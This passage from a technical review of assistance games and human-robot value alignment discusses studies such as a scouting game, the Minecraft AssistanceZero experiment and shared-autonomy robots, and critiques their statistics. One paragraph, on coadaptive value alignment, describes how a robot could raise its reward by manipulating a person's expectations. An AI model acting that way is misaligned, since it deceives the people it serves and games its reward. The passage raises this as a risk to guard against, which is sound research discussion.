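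A demonstration should therefore show the robot resolving each trade-off both ways. That is easy in this driving task, which has four kinds of situation with two strategies each. For a household robot, the designer would first have to find out what the strategies are.

A robot that can talk can tell people about its goal instead of waiting for a situation that reveals it. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people imagine meeting a warehouse robot and asking what it is doing. They see a map and the robot's statements, then predict its goal and plan. The robot always collects two objects and leaves by one of three doors. With four objects on the map, there are 18 possible goals, and a well-chosen sentence can rule out most of them.

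### Explaining an estimate while it changes

A robot that learns from its user has to keep her informed as its estimate of θ changes. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game in which a human commander works with three robot scouts. The scouts have to find a safe path across a 20 × 20 map and can see only the tiles near them. On the way, they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles and collect resources.

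Only the commander knows how much each of these four goals matters. Her value function is a list of four nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and a plan's value is the weighted sum of what it achieves on each goal. Because this sum is linear in the weights, the scouts can plan with their average estimate of the weights without storing a full probability distribution over them. They start with an estimate of 0.25 for each goal.

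In every round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each one. The scouts then update the weights and move. They make only one set of proposals per round, so the commander can't steer them by rejecting routes until she gets the one she wants.

The scouts propose the plan that is best under their current weights, which shows her their current estimate of what she wants. If devices matter to her and all three routes avoid them, she can see that the estimate is wrong. Yuan and colleagues decided against choosing the most informative proposal, as is done with comparison queries, because it is usually the one the scouts are least certain about, which could make them look unreliable.

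The scouts interpret her answer in two stages. A literal reading assumes that she probably accepts a proposal if plans that include it suit her better than plans without it. The pragmatic reading also assumes that she chose the combination of answers that would bring the scouts' weights closest to hers. If m is her feedback, g(m) the direction in which the literal reading moves the weights, and η the size of the step, the update is

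$$\bar\theta' = \bar\theta + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\big(g(m) - \mathbb{E}[g]\big)$$

The expectation covers all eight combinations of answers she could have given. The constant β₂ sets how carefully the scouts assume she chose among them.

Consider an example with a single proposal and only the weight for saving time, where g is 1 if she accepts and −1 if she rejects, η = 0.05 and β₂ = 10. If she accepts, the literal reading raises the weight from 0.25 to 0.30, and the pragmatic term raises it further to about 0.35. The scouts assume she understands how a literal robot learns, but they don't go a level further and assume she anticipates their pragmatic reading.

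### How the scouts explained themselves, and what people learned

A program wrote the explanations by filling in templates with information from the planner. The templates differed in features such as whether they described an alternative plan. After each round, participants rated their satisfaction, and the program used a hidden Markov model (a standard way to track something hidden that changes over time) to estimate which kinds of explanation each person found useful. It also shortened explanations it had already given.

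Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned psychology students to three groups. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief reason, for example that a route was among the top 1% for saving time. The third, the full-explanation group, also learned what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' weights had changed.

The analysis covers 135 people, 45 in each group. Alignment here means Kendall's rank correlation between two orderings of the four goals, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

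| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' weights compared with the person's true weights, at the end | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did the person's estimate of the scouts' weights improve? | no (p = 0.78) | yes (p = 0.002) | yes (p = 0.007) |
| Rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Minutes of play | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts put 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.2 means 60%. Guessing would get half right, so alignment was far from complete even in the best group.

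Explanations helped the scouts learn about the person. The scouts used the same learning rule in all three groups, so the difference must come from people giving more useful feedback. Brief explanations were enough, as the brief and full groups did not differ significantly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy to use the extra detail, or that eight combinations of yes and no are too few to express it.

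Full explanations did help people learn about the scouts. From the middle of the game on, people who received them estimated the scouts' weights more accurately than either of the other groups. The group given brief explanations did better than the proposals-only group only at the end, and the proposals-only group didn't improve. But rounds took longer with full explanations, about two minutes each compared with 1.4 minutes with brief ones.

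Some details weaken these results. Of the 148 people who passed the attention checks, Yuan and colleagues removed 13 because their alignment scores were outliers: four from the proposals-only group, two from the brief group and seven from the full group. Excluding people by the outcome being measured can make differences between groups look more reliable. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between groups, and Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to future work. No group had scouts that used only the literal reading, so the study supports using explanations but doesn't show whether the pragmatic term is worth adding.

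### A large game with a small value space

Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts' search for routes involves 10¹²⁶ possible sequences, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. The scouts have to infer only four weights about the person, three of which can vary independently. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 286 possible value functions, and the study used seven. Four had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except resources.

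A designer with a different task could reuse the general learning rule if the reward is still a weighted sum of known features. If it isn't, Yuan and colleagues say that the plan's value and the gradient have to change, but the two-stage reading of feedback can stay. Several other parts were made for this game:

- the four goals and the way the program measures them
- the shortcuts that reduce millions of possible joint plans to a manageable set
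- the explanation templates and their features
- the yes-or-no feedback on three routes at a time.

The templates would probably take the most work to replace. "Saves time at the cost of exploring" is easy to write for four named goals. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, θ is a whole house, so the robot would need a way to choose which of 1,100 cells to talk about. The scouts were also sure to reach their destination eventually, so people never had to deal with a robot that failed badly.

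### Estimating what the person thinks the robot believes

The pragmatic-pedagogic solution of Fisac and colleagues assumes that the person knows the robot's belief. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, have a simulated person estimate that belief from what the robot does. They use a particle filter with 100 particles, each of which is a belief that the robot might hold. After each step, the algorithm:

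1. updates every particle as the robot would update its own belief
2. gives more weight to particles that predict the action the robot took
3. draws 100 new particles in proportion to those weights.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) had already applied sampling to nested beliefs in general. With ten recipes and probabilities in steps of 0.1, a complete belief about the robot's belief needs 92,377 free numbers, while a sample of 100 particles needs 900.

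The filter still assumes that the person knows the robot's policy and update rule, and is unsure only of what the robot believed at the start. The robot plans as if she already knew its belief, so it never acts to correct a wrong impression. As printed, the filter's final step also leaves her estimate unchanged. It should use Bayes' rule to update her estimate for each goal, but the likelihood in the formula is the same for every goal, so it cancels out in the rescaling. The experiments presumably used something else, perhaps the average of the particles.

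Li and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks. ChefWorld is a version of the cooking task, and in GridWorld the person and the robot move around a grid to points she likes or dislikes. The table lists the methods by the probability the robot gave the true recipe in ChefWorld.

| Rank | Method | Model of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Li and colleagues' particle filter | makes mistakes, estimates the robot's belief |
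| 2 | ECIRL-R, a variant of Malik and colleagues' method | makes mistakes, doesn't estimate the robot's belief |
| 3 | oDec-AIRL, a multi-agent form of IRL | no explicit model |
| 4 | ECIRL, based on Malik and colleagues' method | perfectly rational |

The particle filter also earned the most reward in the two largest kitchens, one with eight recipes and five ingredients and the other with ten recipes and six ingredients. In GridWorld, it came closest to the person's true preferences. The size of these advantages is hard to judge because Li and colleagues give the scores only as charts of averages over ten runs.

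The comparison also changes the simulated person, who uses the joint value function if the method has one and otherwise ignores the robot's actions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the person being more helpful, as in the tests by Malik and colleagues, where most of the benefit came from the person choosing informative actions.

A separate experiment varied the person's rationality, β. Her estimate matched the robot's belief after about 80 steps with β = 10, 140 with β = 5 and 260 with β = 1. With β = 0.5 it never settled. These times are long compared with the 16 or so rounds in the scouting game. The main experiments used β = 1 but ran for only 200 steps.

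Knowing what the robot believes was also not enough for the person to teach it well. When the simulated person was more rational (β = 10 rather than 5), the two parties' beliefs matched more closely, yet the robot was less sure of the true recipe. Li and colleagues suspect that a highly rational person takes fewer actions that teach the robot. All of these results come from simulation, so it is not known whether real people track a robot's beliefs in a similar way.

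### When the person changes too

These methods assume that θ stays the same while the robot learns it. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that people's objectives, expectations and trust change during an interaction, partly because of what the robot does. Their paper proposes a research programme and includes no algorithm or trained robot.

They describe the problem as a POMDP whose state has two parts, the visible task and the person's hidden internal state. The robot's actions can change both. It receives one reward for progress on the task and another for her satisfaction, and has to balance them. If the robot infers that her trust is falling, for example, it might slow down for a while to restore it.

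Adding the person's internal state means the robot's belief has to cover more possibilities. If trust, comfort and expectations each have five levels, there are 125 internal states, and with ten goals the robot has to track 1,250 combinations. It also needs to know how its actions change the person's internal state, which nobody has measured for most tasks.

The proposal also gives the robot a way to increase its reward without helping. Suppose satisfaction is the quality of the result minus what the person expected. If she expects 8 and the robot delivers 6, her satisfaction is −2. If the robot first persuades her to expect 4, her satisfaction with the same result is +2. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that any robot that can influence someone for her benefit can also manipulate her. They argue that an explicit model at least makes safeguards possible, such as a limit on how fast the robot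 may change her trust, but they haven't built or tested any.

Tsoi and colleagues' only data come from a preliminary study with a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. Students drove it remotely with instructions to make it appear competent or incompetent, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This confirms that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, but the study did not measure whether people's objectives changed. The formal model doesn't include changing preferences either, and the paper lists them as future work.

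Researchers have modelled such a change in coaching and measured it in people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to coach people in racing a simulated drone. The hidden quantity is the learner's skill, which can rise after a success or a failure. The program estimates this skill and decides how much to correct her steering. Its reward is how well she would fly alone, so it sometimes lets her make mistakes. She wants to fly well now, with help, so the two have different rewards and the usual reduction of an assistance game doesn't apply.

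Thirty-three people, 11 per group, flew two laps without help before and after about 40 minutes of practice. Lap times fell by an average of 27.9% with the new coach (p = 0.005), 11.3% with a coach that withdrew help on a fixed schedule, and 6.2% with one that intervened as little as possible. Only the first reduction was significant, and the differences between coaches were not (p = 0.09 to 0.16). Participants became better pilots, but the tests and questionnaire did not measure whether they understood what the coach was pursuing.

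## Testing the assistant with real people

An assistant can do well with the simulated person it trained with and still be little use to anyone else. The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues is a good example of how to check for this, because they tested their assistant first with a simulated person and then with 16 real ones.

### Three ways to train a Minecraft assistant

This test compares AssistanceZero with assistants trained the way companies train commercial ones. One is a "pretrained" assistant, similar to tools that complete a programmer's code. To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues had their cloned human model build 10,000 houses, deleted the plans from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the next action. The assistant then does what it predicts the person would do, favoring likelier actions more strongly than the network's probabilities do. For example, if the network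 gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, the assistant picks the first 79% of the time. In practice, it builds when it is confident and otherwise does nothing.

The other competitor starts from the pretrained network and learns to imitate an expert human assistant. Developers of language models use this step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to train a model on answers people have written.

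| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% |
| Imitation-tuned (SFT) | 90.4% | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 27% of her actions, while the other two assistants saved about 2%. The error range for AssistanceZero is nearly three times as wide as the others', which suggests that its figures come from around 100 episodes, although the text gives 1,000 for every assistant. The difference in actions saved is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

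A bigger concern is that AssistanceZero had trained with the same piKL model that played the person in this test, while Laidlaw and colleagues built and tuned the other two assistants with the cloned model, which works much more slowly. The cross-play results described earlier suggest that AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't depend on one partner, but all the partners in those tests were also programs.

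### Five builds of the same house

In the human study, 16 participants each got a different house from the test set and built it five times. The first build was practice. They then built the house once alone, once with the SFT assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. Participants saw the plan as a transparent blueprint, which the assistants couldn't see. Laidlaw and colleagues confirm that none of the assistants, including the human expert, had seen the houses before.

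After each build, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-tuned (SFT) | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero covered about 61% of the distance from the SFT assistant to the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place and describe a sizeable gap between the two in another, and the second description fits better. AssistanceZero's ability to learn from corrections, as with the overbuilt walls described earlier, impressed participants.

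Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Laidlaw and colleagues show the size of this reduction only in a box plot, on an axis from 40% fewer actions to 20% more, and give no average in the main text or appendices. The 27% reduction comes from the simulated person, so it isn't the result for real people.

### Practice, order and a one-sided test

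Building the same house repeatedly keeps the difficulty constant and lets each participant serve as their own comparison. But people also get better with practice. Suppose someone needs 200 actions on the first scored build, then 190, 180 and 170, only because they make fewer mistakes. If everyone built alone first and with the assistant last, a useless assistant would appear to save 15% of the actions.

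Laidlaw and colleagues dealt with this using a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition appears equally often in each position. In the example, every condition would then average 185 actions. The design doesn't remove all the effects of order, because someone who has just played with the expert may rate AssistanceZero more harshly than someone who has just played with the SFT assistant. Participants didn't know whether the three assistants differed, which should make their expectations matter less, though they may have guessed which one was human.

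The study did not test the assistant with people who were still working out what they wanted. By the first scored build, every participant had already built the house once and could see the blueprint. Real users hesitate and change their minds, and an assistant that treats every placed block as evidence of a fixed plan could do worse with them.

The significance test was one-sided, so it could detect only a reduction in actions. A one-sided p-value of 0.05 equals a two-sided one of 0.10 when the result goes in the predicted direction. With 16 people whose savings have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average saving of 8.8% would pass the one-sided test, but a two-sided test would require 10.7%. A two-sided test would have been the better choice because assistants can also get in the way, as one of the PPO variants did in simulation when it undid more than it built.

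### The competitors that were missing

The SFT assistant learned from only nine recorded episodes of the expert, far fewer examples than companies use to fine-tune language models. Laidlaw and colleagues did tune it extensively, trying 540 combinations of settings for 100 simulated episodes each and the best 20 for another 1,000 each, or 74,000 episodes in total.

The comparison is fairer than it looks because AssistanceZero's simulated person came from the same small set of recordings. With about 18 recorded episodes, building a simulated person and using it to plan worked better than copying an expert. A team with thousands of expert episodes could get a different result, and the study gives no way to predict how many episodes imitation would need to catch up.

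Laidlaw and colleagues also did not include an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for behaviour that people prefer and is the usual next step after SFT for language models. They give several reasons. RLHF usually assumes that one agent acts, and Minecraft has two. For language models, people compare conversations that differ only in the last reply. In Minecraft, they would have to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and nobody can say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The researchers add that SFT alone often comes close to RLHF in language models.

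The point about single actions is convincing, but it rules out only one way of collecting feedback. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of behaviour, and a person could do the same with one-minute clips of an assistant building. Watching 700 pairs would take about 23 hours. The resulting assistant might still learn to do nothing, as the one trained with PPO did, but that would be worth knowing. The comparison between SFT and RLHF in language models is weaker support, since SFT didn't produce a good assistant in Minecraft.

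The human study therefore supports AssistanceZero over one weak alternative and over no help at all. The study didn't include PPO, the other human models or the version without search, so the ratings don't show which component of the method benefits real people.

### Deciding what counts as help

Researchers can repeat tests with simulated people thousands of times, but they need real people to find out what the simulation got wrong. *MindZero* reports both simulated tests in grid and household tasks and a study in which a small open-weight model gave human users effective help in real time. The grid tests score a helper by how much sooner the person finishes, so a helper that commits too early to the wrong goal can score badly.

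A test can involve new goals or new people, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. The Minecraft study included both. *Assistax* (2025), a set of five simulated assistive-robot tasks, focuses on new people. Its robot has to adapt to partners whose behaviour it hasn't seen before, as it would in a care home where staff and visitors keep changing. *Assistax* points out that many existing simulators treat the person as static or scripted, so the robot doesn't need to adapt.

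A designer also has to choose between measuring effort and measuring results. Counting only the person's actions rewards an assistant that leaves the house unfinished or discourages her from building, so the simulated comparison also reports completion. In the human study, participants had to finish the house, so counting actions was enough. But the count covers only placed and broken blocks, not walking, waiting, or checking whether the assistant has misplaced something.

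Task completion can also be misleading. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) simulates a robot bathing a person with a deformable body. The designers set the body's response to pressure by having a real robot arm push on a medical manikin. They found that a robot can complete the task while making contact that isn't physically valid. The benchmark gives the policy only images and reserves the other data for scoring. An assistance game needs the same separation, because any leak of θ into the assistant's input would make the inference look better than it is.

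Testers should check that a person needed the robot's help before crediting it with a success. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) studies a simulated robot that helps people stand up from a seat. The researchers repeated 60 successful attempts with the robot stopping partway through the lift, and all 60 failed. They also varied the simulated person's physical capability, and a robot trained only with people at a quarter of full capability did better than one trained only with people at full capability. A test with strong, cooperative partners could therefore hide the failures that matter most.

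People's opinions of an assistant can differ from its measured effect. In the cooking study by Malik and colleagues, most volunteers preferred the robot whose measured advantage was only marginal. Minecraft participants answered ten questions, including whether the assistant understood their intentions and whether they could predict what it would do. Those answers record what people felt they understood. To measure what they actually understood, a designer could pause the game, ask them which blocks the assistant will place next, and compare their answers with what it does. The scouting-game study used a similar test, in which people estimated the scouts' weights.

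### Tests on physical robots

*Assistron* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart, on a physical robot, to the Minecraft study. The person uses speech and a joystick to direct the robot in rearranging objects to match a layout it doesn't know. The robot infers what she is trying to do and combines her commands with those of a vision-language-action model. Seventeen novices practised and then used each method in random order. *Assistron* halved the time they spent actively controlling the robot, compared with the joystick alone. Participants also filled in a satisfaction survey and the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The NASA-TLX is a sensible addition because someone who has let go of the joystick may still be watching the robot closely.

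*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) gave people a second job while they supervised a robot, which is closer to how someone would use one at home. The robot's policy for requesting help came from simulation, and in the physical study it scored higher on progress per alert and on the share of alerts that succeeded. Participants found it hard to divide their attention and said the alerts helped most when they were busy with the other job. They also watched for signs of trouble themselves, such as the robot slowing down or going back over the same area.

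Progress per alert needs a second measure because a robot can score higher while doing less work. A robot that asks once and completes 10 units of work scores 10, while one that asks four times and completes 20 units scores 5.

Another useful test changes the goal partway through, which breaks the usual assumption that θ stays fixed. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), 12 people steered a robot towards stationery on a desk, and in some trials a sound cued them to switch to a different item. The study measured disagreement as one minus the average cosine of the angle between the person's command and the robot's, so commands in the same direction score 0, those at right angles score 1 and opposite ones score 2. Participants also reported how clearly the robot communicated its help, which captured felt disagreement.

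Small samples limit most of these studies, especially when researchers divide participants into subgroups. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) compared five kinds of help with moving a cursor, using 12 people and 72 trials per person. It reports a 12.3% improvement for the least skilled quarter (p < 0.01), which is three people. Many trials can show that those three improved, but three people are too few to establish much about other beginners.

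Benchmarks have the same problem with tasks. *HRIBench* (2026) tests whether robots that handle objects well also collaborate well, in three different roles. Its designers generated 2,000 interactions, but only 786 passed their automatic and manual checks. Each task has 50 interactions for adapting the robot and ten for testing it. If a robot succeeds in seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so ten tests on one task can't distinguish a good collaborator from a mediocre one. For a small test on a real robot arm, the designers collected 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks.

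### Varying one quantity at a time

The Minecraft study shows that AssistanceZero can help people on one large problem. It doesn't show how the help changes as the problem grows, because every house fits the same grid and every assistant faces the same range of goals. Comparing the study with earlier assistance games doesn't show this either, because the task length and the number of states, actions and goals all changed together.

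The cooking study by Malik and colleagues was tiny, but in this respect it had a better design. It increased the number of recipes from two to five while people did the same kind of task, and the advantage of one robot appeared only at five. A similar test in Minecraft could look like this:

| Quantity to vary | Possible levels | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 10, 20 or 40 yes-or-no design choices per house | number of blocks, recordings |
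| Length of the task | 50, 100 or 200 blocks | design choices, recordings |
| Recordings of people | 5, 10 or 18 episodes | houses, training steps |
| Computing | 10, 30 or 100 simulations per action in training | houses, recordings |

The design choices might be whether the house has a chimney or which side the door is on. Ten such two-way choices give 1,024 possible houses, and 40 give about a trillion. However many choices there are, the designer can keep some combinations out of training so that the assistant always faces new houses in testing. Shortening the list of training houses and testing on the same list would change two things at once, making the goals both fewer and more familiar.

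Raw savings are hard to compare across levels, since a larger house may offer more chances to help. One solution is to add an assistant that can see the plan, as Woodward and colleagues did, and measure what share of its help the real assistant provides:

$$\text{share of possible help} = \frac{C_{\text{alone}} - C_{\text{assistant}}}{C_{\text{alone}} - C_{\text{informed}}}$$

Here C is the number of actions the person takes to finish. If she takes 200 alone, 150 with the assistant and 100 with an assistant that sees the plan, the share is 50%. In the main experiment of Woodward and colleagues, the pair scored 4.6, compared with 4.0 alone and 4.9 with an informed assistant. The same calculation with these scores instead of actions gives 67%.

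A graph should show this share alongside the computing time and the human time at each level. Suppose the share stays at 60% as the number of design choices rises from 10 to 20 to 40, but training time rises from one day to four to 16. A graph of the share alone would be flat, even though training time is growing with the square of the number of choices and 80 choices would take 64 days.

Participants' time usually limits the test. People building alone in Minecraft had finished 95% of the house after 20 minutes, so 16 people building five houses each would need up to about 27 hours in total. Short tasks make it practical to measure a full curve. In *SoftNash* (2025), which studies forces that guide a hand-held stylus, 12 people tried six settings of one parameter and two comparison modes. Each trial lasted 60 seconds, so the tracking took eight minutes per person. The parameter controls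 the style of help, but the same design would also work for varying the size of the problem.

Detecting a gradual decline takes more people than detecting that an assistant helps at all. If the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, testing 16 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 15 points. For the same chance of detecting a 7-point gap, such as a fall in savings from 27% to 20%, a study needs about 66 people.

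Few teams can afford that at every level, so a practical plan is to use simulated people at every level and real people only at the smallest and largest. If the assistant's help drops by about the same amount for both groups between those two levels, the simulated results are probably a fair guide to the levels in between. If it drops much more for real people, the human model is failing on the larger problem, and the designer should collect more recordings at that level before spending more on computing.
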